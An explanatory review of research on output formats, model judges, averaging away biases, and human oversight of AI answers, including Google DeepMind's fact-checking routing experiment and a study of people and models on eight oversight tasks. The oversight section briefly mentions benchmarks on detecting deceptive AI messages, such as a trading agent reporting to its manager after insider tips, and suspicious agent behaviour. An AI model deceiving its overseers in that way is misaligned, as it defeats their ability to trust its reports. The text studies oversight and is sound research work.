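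Lee and colleagues found that the length of the replies was a likely reason. Most structured replies were shorter than the free ones, and models were most likely to go from a correct answer to an incorrect one when the length changed a lot. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens.

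Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. But when software forced one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, to use a layout called XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. It sometimes filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints".

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about where the loss arises. Across three open models, asking for JSON changed scores by anywhere from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7. Enforcing JSON lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports even larger effects in both directions. Constraints raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but cut the first-attempt accuracy of the much larger Hermes 4 405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.

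When Nguyen and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained replies with the same prompt and layout, the constrained replies were consistently at least as accurate. The largest gains, of up to 17.4 points, came from rules that also described the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters for a question about four names. Part of the benefit comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted a correct answer as wrong if software couldn't extract it. This scoring is reasonable for a developer whose software has to use the answer, but the gains it produces don't show that the model reasoned any better. Forcing the model to start with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

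These results conflict less than they seem to. Constraints on a finished answer are safe if they allow the correct one. Constraints that also apply to the reasoning can help or do great damage, depending on the model and the layout. A developer can avoid most of the risk by letting the model reason first. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes doing this in a single reply, with the software applying the constraints only after the model writes a particular trigger token. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the method added fewer than 15 tokens.

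### Prompts, scales and models for a judge

The form of a request also matters when a model grades other texts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate more than 1,000 sentences, about half for sentiment and half for toxicity. They combined each model with three prompts, from a bare instruction to a long guide with examples, and four rating scales, which gave 120 judges for each task. They converted the ratings to a scale of 1 to 7 and compared them with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people.

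The judges' average ratings were close to the human ones, with a typical difference of only 0.11 points. The table shows how far a judge's average rating moved when the researchers changed one choice and kept the others fixed:

| Choice changed | Sentiment: average (largest) | Toxicity: average (largest) | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 (0.24) | 0.19 (0.93) | 0.07 (0.29) |
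| Prompt detail | 0.05 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.71) | 0.13 (0.44) |
| Model | 0.08 (0.39) | 0.15 (0.53) | 0.15 (0.53) |

The choice of rating scale caused the largest single shift, 0.93 points, but most of its effect on toxicity ratings came from the scale from −3 to 3. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the zero was the problem. A completely harmless sentence should get −3 on that scale, but a model could easily read 0 as "neutral" and give that instead. A 0 converts to 4 out of 7, which makes a harmless sentence look moderately toxic. When this scale was excluded, the choice of model mattered most on both tasks. It also had the most consistent effect on whether a judge rated too high or too low.

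In a second task, the judges had to decide whether 600 answers to difficult questions matched reference answers. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers treated the judges' own agreement as the correct verdict in most cases. Longer prompts barely changed accuracy but made the judges stricter. With the shortest prompt, 81% of their errors were wrong answers they had accepted, compared with 52% with the longest.

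Vaugrante and Hagendorff then averaged the ratings of three judges at a time. Groups of three different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, had 37.0% less bias than a single judge on sentiment and 34.6% less on toxicity. In absolute terms the reductions are small, from about 0.07 to 0.04 points on sentiment and from 0.16 to 0.10 on toxicity. As with averaged forecasts, part of the improvement is automatic, because a group can never be more biased than its average member. The size of the reduction is more informative, because it depends on how often one judge's high ratings offset another's low ones. When the three models shared the same prompt and scale, bias fell by 27.9% on sentiment and 18.6% on toxicity.

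Averaging one model's toxicity ratings across three scales reduced bias by 25.2%, mostly because it diluted the ratings from one bad scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Without that scale, the reduction was only 4.6%. Averaging across scales brought the bias down to about 0.12 points, while a single judge that never used the bad scale had an average bias of 0.11, at a third of the cost.

### Averaging over option orders

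Ding found that a model can favour an option because of its position in the list. Averaging over different orders can remove this preference completely under certain conditions.

Take a question with two options, A and B. Suppose the content of the options gives A an advantage of $c$ in log-odds, and coming first gives either option an advantage of $p$. A's total advantage is $c+p$ when it comes first and $c-p$ when it comes second. The average is

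$$\frac{(c+p)+(c-p)}{2}=c$$

and the effect of position disappears. If $c$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 2, the model gives A a probability of 92% when A comes first and 18% when it comes second. Averaging these probabilities gives 55%, so A wins narrowly. A developer who recorded only the model's preferred option would get one vote for each and learn nothing about which the model favours on content.

Four versions of a four-option question are enough to put each option in every position once. The method is exact only if a position gives the same advantage to any option placed there. It can't be used with options such as "all of the above", whose meaning depends on the order.

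Even when averaging works, it removes only the effect of position. If the model favors the wrong option because of its content, averaging makes the wrong answer more consistent. The average can also hide the model's uncertainty. A developer who keeps the separate answers can see when the answer changed with the order and treat that question as doubtful.

Shuffling the options once for each question can correct a model's test score without improving its answers. Suppose a model always picks the first of four options, and the correct one comes first in 40% of the questions on a test. The model scores 40% without knowing anything. After shuffling, it would score about 25%, which is a fairer measure of its knowledge, but position would still decide every answer. Shuffling turns the systematic error into a random one, which averaging over several orders could then remove.

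### Averaging over wordings

The wording of a question is harder to balance than the order of its answer options. Four options have only 24 possible orders, so a developer can try them all, but nobody can list every way to word a question. The developer has to choose some wordings, and all of them may bias the model in the same direction.

Sometimes two wordings are natural opposites, such as the success and failure versions in Jhang's experiment. Averaging the two answers removes the difference between them, but not an error they share. Suppose the correct answer is 57%. If a model answers 66% to the success wording and 48% to the failure wording, the average is exactly right. If it answers 76% and 58%, the average is 67%, which is 10 points too high. The answers differ by 18 points in both cases, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

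Evidence from model judges suggests that much of the error is of this shared kind. On both of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, varying only the prompt reduced bias less than using different models did. In Kohli's panel, changing the wording or order of the labels barely changed the effective number of votes. A developer who wants to average out a model's biases therefore has more to gain from adding a second model than from rewriting the prompt.

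An answer format that narrows the gap between wordings can also increase the error, so a developer who compares formats by the gap alone may choose the less accurate one. In one of Jhang's exploratory tests, the gap fell from 6.9 to 5.0 points when Gemma 4 was asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, but the average error rose from 7.0 to 10.2. The test had only 30 answers per format, and the gap was measured on only four of the five scales used for the error.

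## Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment: sending uncertain cases to people

People can catch some of the errors that averaging leaves in place, but a developer has to choose which answers to send them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reported a Google DeepMind experiment that tested one way to choose and used all three remedies. A model checked facts in a fixed format, software took a majority vote over repeated runs, and people took over the sentences on which the runs disagreed most.

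The test set contained 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot wrote in late 2023 and early 2024 in reply to a realistic range of user questions. The researchers give "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" as an example. Three raters trained in fact-checking marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority's label as correct.

### How the model checked a sentence

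The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people, so that it followed five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Copy out the most relevant passages word for word, with their web addresses.
4. Explain what the evidence shows about each claim, and rate the claim.
5. Rate the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

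The model might split the sentence "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C" into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that they contain a useful amount. It might quote one passage that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another that gives the vitamin C content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg.

The model did this 50 times for each sentence. Software discarded any output that broke the format, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the model's answer, and the share of remaining outputs that gave that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%. Confidence could not fall below 50% because there were only two possible verdicts.

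A confidence score is *calibrated* if answers given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that their model's score was fairly well calibrated. More importantly for their purposes, the model was more accurate than people when its confidence was high and less accurate when its confidence was low.

### The gain from 280 sentences

People recruited through the online platform Prolific rated the same sentences using their own web searches, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence. The researchers then looked for a confidence threshold for handing sentences to people and settled on 0.62. The final verdict was the human raters' majority vote when confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the model's verdict otherwise.

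| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sentences at or below 0.62 | Other 1,638 sentences (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
| People's majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| Combination | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92.4% |

The combination was more accurate than either the model or the people alone, a result researchers call *complementarity*. Its lead over the model was statistically significant (p = 0.012). The paper's appendix gives the people's overall accuracy as 84.7% rather than 80.6%, but both figures are below the model's.

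The size of the gain follows from simple arithmetic. If $s$ is the share of cases that go to people, and $H$ and $M$ are the accuracy of the people and the model on those cases, the combination improves on the model by

$$G = s\,(H-M)$$

Here $s$ is 280 / 1,918, or 14.6%, and $H-M$ is 10.8 percentage points. Their product is 1.6 points, the difference between 87.7% and 89.3%. People were right on about 200 of the 280 sentences and the model on about 169, so the gain comes from about 30 sentences.

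Those 30 sentences took an estimated 110 hours of work, based on 5.5 ratings for each of 280 sentences and the later experiments' pace of about 14 ratings an hour. Having people rate every sentence would take almost seven times as long and be less accurate.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. The threshold still worked when they collected new human ratings of the same sentences, but that doesn't show it would suit different sentences or a different model.

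### Ten ways to assist the raters

The model's output contains more than a verdict, and some of it might help people with the 280 difficult sentences, even though the model was less accurate on them than the people were. To test this, the researchers divided a new round of raters into ten groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked without assistance. Eight saw different selections from the model's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", made up of one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

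Individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences shows how differently the forms of assistance worked:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

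Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the model was right, but much worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. This is *over-reliance*, which means accepting a model's wrong answer on a question the person would have got right unaided. Adding the model's confidence score did not prevent it, even though the score was fairly well calibrated and the raters had several warnings that the output could be misleading. Showing only the verdict and confidence score also caused over-reliance, though less.

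Showing raters only the selected quotations helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters still had to decide what the quotations implied, and the quotations may be sound even when the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. Search results without the selected quotations made little difference, at 68.7%, so the useful part seems to have been the model's selection of passages.

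The debate group scored 64.9%, which was not significantly different from the score of raters with no assistance. Seeing both sides prevented over-reliance but also stopped raters from benefiting when the model was right. This was not a strong test of debate, because the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both verdicts, and raters had to read twice as much text as in any other group.

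The evidence that reasoning and verdicts can mislead people (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that quotations help them overall (p = 0.023). Quotations were the only one of nine forms of assistance to produce a significant improvement, and that result would not be significant after a strict adjustment for nine comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. Raters also spent longer on each sentence when they had assistance, particularly when it included evidence, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

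In a further test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences that the model had got wrong, a barely significant increase. But raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. With the bonus, evidence-assisted raters scored 72.4% and unassisted raters 68.9%, which was not a significant difference.

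### How much of the improvement was practice?

The ten groups were too small for a reliable majority vote, so the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw only search results and evidence. These raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using it in place of the unassisted vote raised the combination's accuracy on the full set from 89.3% to 91.3%.

However, the unassisted vote used ratings from the first experiment, while anyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment could join the later, evidence-assisted one. Many of the assisted raters may therefore have had more practice, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this could have contributed to their high accuracy.

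Practice may have improved the raters' scores. In a later wave of experiments with the same pool of raters, individuals without assistance scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3% in the ten-group test. This 6.8-point gain was slightly larger than the 6.0 points that evidence had added.

| Source of verdicts on the 280 sentences | Accuracy of the combination on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| First experiment, no assistance | 89.3% |
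| Evidence-assisted raters, some of them practised | 91.3% |
| Later wave, no assistance | 90.3% |
| Later wave, evidence | 90.5% |
| Later wave, full output | 88.9% |

Seeing the model's evidence no longer gave practised raters a significant benefit, and seeing its full output (evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence) made them less accurate. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1% without assistance and 70.0% with the full output.

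Two rough calculations suggest that practice accounts for about half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. In the ten-group test, where the groups worked at about the same time, evidence added 6.0 points to individual accuracy. A gain of that size on 14.6% of the sentences would raise overall accuracy by 0.9 points. In the later wave, practised raters without assistance brought the combination's accuracy to 90.3%, 1.0 point higher than in the first experiment.

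Neither calculation is exact. The raters in the later wave had more time to practise than those in the evidence-assisted experiment, which would exaggerate the effect of practice. But their votes were based on about 3.6 ratings per sentence instead of 5.5, which would hide some of the effect. Part of the apparent effect could also be due to less accurate raters being more likely to leave. An unassisted group drawn from the same people at the same time as the evidence-assisted one would have given a much clearer answer.

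However that question is settled, sending the least certain sentences to people improved on the model alone in every wave, with or without assistance. This might not hold with a current model, because the researchers built their fact-checker on a 2024 model, and a more accurate one would leave people fewer errors to correct.

### Learning when to defer

The DeepMind rule depends only on the model's confidence, not on how likely a person is to be right about a particular case. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about one sentence and a person has a 60% chance. On another sentence, the model has an 80% chance and the person 95%. A threshold of 75% would send the first sentence to the person and leave the second with the model, so each would go to whichever is less likely to be right.

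*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that try to predict both chances. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train two functions on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and the expert's answer. A *classifier* predicts the answer, and a *rejector* decides whether to use the classifier's prediction or the expert's. If $x$ is the case, $y$ the correct answer, $h(x)$ the classifier's answer and $m$ the expert's, the aim is to minimise

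$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\big]$$

where $r(x)$ is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is just the share of cases on which whoever answers is wrong. The best possible rule sends a case to the expert when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

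In other words, the expert should answer if they are at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess.

Computers can't easily minimise $L$ directly, because a small change in the model usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as one more possible answer alongside the real ones. If $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and $p_\perp$ the probability it gives to "defer", the training penalty for one case is

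$$-\ln p_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\ln p_\perp$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the correct answer a high probability. The second rewards it for giving "defer" a high probability, only on cases the expert got right. After training, the system defers whenever "defer" has the highest probability. With enough data, minimising this penalty gives the same rule as minimising $L$.

Most work on these methods assumes that the expert's accuracy stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they recognised as healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule trained on the early results would send them too many cases later. The DeepMind raters improved over time, so a rule trained on their early ratings would have sent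 them too few.

Mou and colleagues designed a rejector that takes account of the expert's recent performance. If an expert has just made several mistakes, the system can give more cases to the classifier until the expert recovers. The system gets feedback on the expert only from deferred cases that someone later checks, so deferring fewer cases also leaves less evidence of whether the expert has recovered. In tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, the method was more accurate than standard learning to defer. The experts were simulated, although some followed the accuracy curves of real people labelling images.

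### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A developer might care more about a minimum standard for the answers that nobody checks than about the highest overall accuracy. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a way to set such a standard for model judges that choose the better of two responses. The developer specifies how often the judge must agree with people, and the method finds a confidence threshold that meets that target. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge is also not confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and the developer can pass the case to a person.

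To measure the judge's confidence, the researchers prompt it five times, each time with examples of a different set of human preferences, and average the probabilities it gives to each response. They call these prompts *simulated annotators*. Confidence is high if the judge favours the same response whichever examples the prompt contains.

Setting the threshold requires a *calibration set*, a few hundred cases with known human preferences. The software starts with a very high threshold and gradually lowers it, so the judge accepts more cases. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the accepted cases and calculates how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be. It stops when that upper limit exceeds the developer's target.

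Suppose a developer will tolerate disagreement on 10% of accepted cases and wants 90% certainty of meeting that target. At one threshold, the judge accepts 200 calibration cases and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge accepts 300 cases and disagrees on 27, or 9%. That rate is below 10%, but its upper limit is 11.5%, so the threshold fails and the developer uses the higher one.

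If $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of disagreement and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of missing the target, the guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people}\mid \text{confidence}\geq\lambda)\;\geq\;1-\alpha$$

where $\lambda$ is the chosen threshold.

Jung and colleagues tested the method with three models as judges, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-4, and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the system met the target in 90.8% of splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, it met the target in 91.0% of splits and gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases. When GPT-4 judged every conversation, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time.

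When the researchers did not use the upper limit and instead chose the lowest threshold at which GPT-4's observed disagreement was below the target, GPT-4 met the 90% target on the summaries in only 47.5% of splits.

The cases without a verdict are also harder for people. When several people compared the same two chatbot responses, an average of 90% chose the majority's preference on cases the system had judged, and 82% on those it had not. A developer who sends the remaining cases to one person should therefore expect less reliable answers than that person would give on a typical case.

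### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers agreement with people, so it doesn't ensure accuracy on questions that people tend to get wrong. It also applies to the accepted cases as a group, so a judge that meets a 90% target overall could agree with people on 95% of easy cases and only 60% of a rarer, harder kind.

The calibration cases must also resemble the cases that come later. Jung and colleagues tested a moderate change by calibrating the judges on responses from one group of chatbots and evaluating them on responses from another. The system still met its target in more than 90% of splits, although its coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%. Both sets of conversations came from the same collection, so the test doesn't show how the system would perform if users asked about a different subject.

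The method also assumes that the judge disagrees with people less often as its confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this isn't always true of GPT-4, even with simulated annotators. They trained a small separate network to estimate confidence from the judge's probabilities, and judges that used it met their targets more often. A poor ranking can also reduce coverage, because one bad group of high-confidence cases is enough to end the search early.

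The assumption that agreement rises with confidence becomes less realistic when a judge has to choose among many responses. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared agreement at 20 confidence thresholds and counted how often a higher threshold had lower agreement than a lower one. When Qwen2.5-72B judged summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with 20 candidates. If confidence were unrelated to agreement, the figure would be about 50%.

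Their solution is to have the judge first narrow the candidates to a shortlist, then choose from it only if it is confident enough. The figure was at most 8% at either stage. If 95% of shortlists contain the response people prefer, and the judge picks correctly from those shortlists 95% of the time, the overall guarantee is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This assumes that the shortlist is no less reliable when the judge is confident.

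### Confident errors

The weakness of all these rules is that a person never sees an error if the model is confident enough. In the DeepMind experiment, the model was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of these errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, stayed in the final results because the model's confidence was above the threshold. Even if people had been right on all 280 sentences, the combination would have scored only 93.5%.

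With a higher threshold, people would see more of these errors but would also overturn more of the model's correct verdicts. In the later wave of the experiment, the best threshold was 0.75 or lower for every form of assistance.

Routing helps much less when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing with GPT-5 mini and non-expert raters on 952 questions about specialist knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects. The model alone scored 68.9% and the best routing rule 69.3%, a difference of about four questions. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule could have raised accuracy far more. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception tasks its confidence had an AUROC of about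 0.5, no better than chance. In a wider test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that routing scored an average of 0.3 points lower than the better of the model and the people.

A developer can measure how often the model is confidently wrong by having trained fact-checkers label a random sample of the answers that the rule would accept. In the DeepMind experiment, a random sample of 100 such sentences would have contained about eight errors. Checking a sample doesn't correct the errors outside it, but it can show whether the threshold is safe enough to use and whether the model's confidence has become less reliable since the developer set the threshold.

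## People and models on eight oversight tasks

The gain in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment was unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

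Each result is expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, so that experiments with different measures can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Across 370 results, people and models together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the better of the two is chosen using the same noisy results.

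The outcome depended mostly on who was better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (an effect of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One team tested the same set-up on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. They classified photographs of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

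Combinations also did better at creating content (0.19) than at choosing between fixed options (−0.27). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

Few of those experiments used generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with experiments that did, and found the same pattern in 420 papers. The combination scored 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against either people or the AI alone, whichever did better, or −0.20 without outlying experiments. Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments differed in many other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers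 at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

### The eight tasks

An average score can't show whether people and a model fail on the same questions, so Shi and colleagues collected answers from both on 3,957 items from eight datasets. All the datasets involve oversight, which here means checking whether an AI system's output or behaviour is correct, honest or safe, or answering the kinds of question that such checks depend on.

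| Dataset | What the person or model must decide | Items |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which of four statements about a culture are true | 1,227 |
| Attune | Which of two chatbot replies a user preferred | 800 |
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse | 640 |
| Liars' Bench | Whether an AI's last message is deceptive | 464 |
| BBEH-Safety | The answer to a reasoning puzzle | 300 |
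| FACTS | The answer to a factual question that needs a web search | 300 |
| Diff-Aware | When differences between groups of people matter, according to legal and medical sources | 120 |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious | 106 |

The researchers recruited 416 people through Prolific, from a pool that regularly does AI-related tasks. They did not have to be experts in the subject. Three people judged each item without help, three others judged it with one kind of help, and another three judged it with a second kind, for a total of 35,613 judgements. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the people's answer. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, both now less capable than the best available models.

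The researchers looked for datasets on which a model scored below 70%, and rejected several on which models made few errors. The results therefore come from tasks that are hard for models, where people have more errors to correct than they would in everyday use.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues call the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong the *opportunity*. The reverse, the share that the model gets right and people get wrong, is the *risk*. Without help, people and Sonnet compared as follows (the shares on which both were right or both wrong follow from the published figures):

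| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

An oracle choosing between people and Sonnet would fail only on the 22.0% that both got wrong. If $A$ is the model's accuracy and $\Omega$ the opportunity, its accuracy is

$$O = A + \Omega = 65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

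When a real routing rule sends an item to people, it gains a correct answer if the item is from the opportunity cell and loses one if it is from the risk cell. Sending every item to people would gain 12.7 points and lose 15.5, so the rule has to be selective.

Even a very good rule would fall short of 78.0%, because people are sometimes right only by luck when Sonnet is wrong. At least half of the items have only two possible answers. On those items, people guessing at random would be right on about half of Sonnet's errors, and no rule could predict which ones.

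### What people add to a model

A second model could also correct some of Sonnet's errors at much lower cost, but fewer than people could. On the 3,163 held-out items, Sonnet was right 67.0% of the time. An oracle that picked the correct answer whenever either source had it would have scored 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini, and 79.1% with Sonnet and people. Gemini and the people were almost equally accurate on these items (64.9% and 64.6%), so people added more because their mistakes differed more from Sonnet's. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Some of the differences may reflect random slips rather than different knowledge, since slips also lower a correlation.

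Some of the disagreements follow a pattern. In one part of Liars' Bench, an AI trading agent receives insider tips and then reports to its manager. People correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and made the opposite mistake on only two. Among the more explicit household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused two unsafe ones that people would have allowed. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted.

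On CulturalBench, the number of statements Sonnet marked as true helped predict who was right when Sonnet and people disagreed. When Sonnet marked more than one, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Most of the questions have exactly one true statement, so a developer who knew this could have caught many of Sonnet's errors without asking anyone.

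### Ranked answers and divided subtasks

The researchers tested two ways of helping people:

- **Candidate answers.** Sonnet gave its three most likely answers, each with a short reason, and the person chose or wrote a final answer. The screen showed the candidates in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence, so that people would not simply take the favourite.
- **Divided subtasks.** Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered each several times. Where its answers mostly agreed, it filled in the answer for the person to check. The person answered the rest, and Gemini then either split the remaining problems further or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

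The second method left people with little to do. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

One Attune item shows how both kinds of help can lead people to the same choice. A user asks whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Two replies make the same four points, but one ends by asking whether they resemble what the user saw in a movie. The user had preferred that reply, and all three unassisted people chose it. Sonnet's argument was that the movie question seemed out of place. Gemini filled in the subtasks with the answers that the user had not mentioned a movie, that the reference was irrelevant and that the other reply was better. All six assisted people chose the other reply. Their choice was reasonable given what they could see, because the researchers had left out the earlier conversation, where the movie may well have come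 up. But the three apparently separate reasons in the subtasks all came from one misunderstanding by Gemini.

### Higher accuracy with fewer corrections

The table compares people's answers with and without help, separating items the model got right on its own from those it got wrong. The first and last columns are calculated from the published figures.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All items | Model's errors corrected, as a share of all items |
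|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help (compared with Sonnet) | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% | 7.1% |
| No help (compared with Gemini) | 77.6% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 89.1% | 21.8% | 64.5% | 8.0% |

With Gemini's subtasks, people became more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. This was possible because Gemini was right on about 63% of the items. People gained 11.5 points on those items, which added 7.3 points to their overall accuracy, and lost 14.4 points on the other 37%, which took away 5.3. The net gain was 2.0 points. In the extreme case, people who copied every answer from Sonnet would raise their accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3% without correcting any of its errors.

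For a developer who already has the model's answers, the last column matters more than overall accuracy. Help lowered the score of a perfect routing rule from 78.0% to 72.4% with Sonnet, and from 76.6% to about 71.4% with Gemini. Some of the lost corrections were of safety problems. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, people were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

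Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another was correct, people who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time on Liars' Bench and 16% on Attune. They couldn't see which candidate was the favourite, so the reasons Sonnet gave may have persuaded them.

The effects varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on Diff-Aware by more than 30 points, while candidate answers lowered accuracy on FACTS by 26.3 points. The models could search the web when they answered FACTS questions alone but not when they helped people, so people received worse advice than one would expect from the models' own scores.

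Assistance may work better when people can check it. In the DeepMind experiment, quoted evidence without a verdict did not cause over-reliance. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave law students a model's recommendations on debt cases where the defendant had not responded. Each recommendation linked to the relevant lines or tables in the court papers, so a student could check, for example, whether the date of the last payment fell within the four-year limit. In a randomised trial with 66 students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average legal requirement than those without it, and 25.9% faster. The pooled experiments also usually found a gain over people alone. This result does not show whether students with the assistant did better than the assistant would have done alone.

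### Why the effect of help is uncertain

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 rather than randomly assigning people to them, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. On the household tasks, 11 people made all the unassisted judgements, about 175 each, while 43 people worked with the subtasks and made about 45 each. The unassisted group therefore had far more practice. Practice improved accuracy in the DeepMind experiment, so this difference could explain some of the apparent harm from help.

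Two errors in processing the answers also distorted the comparison initially, before the researchers corrected them. On CulturalBench, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the answers given with subtasks. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset. On FACTS, the unassisted group had about seven answers per question because it included older data, while the assisted groups had about three. A vote of seven is usually more accurate than a vote of three, so assistance appeared to reduce accuracy.

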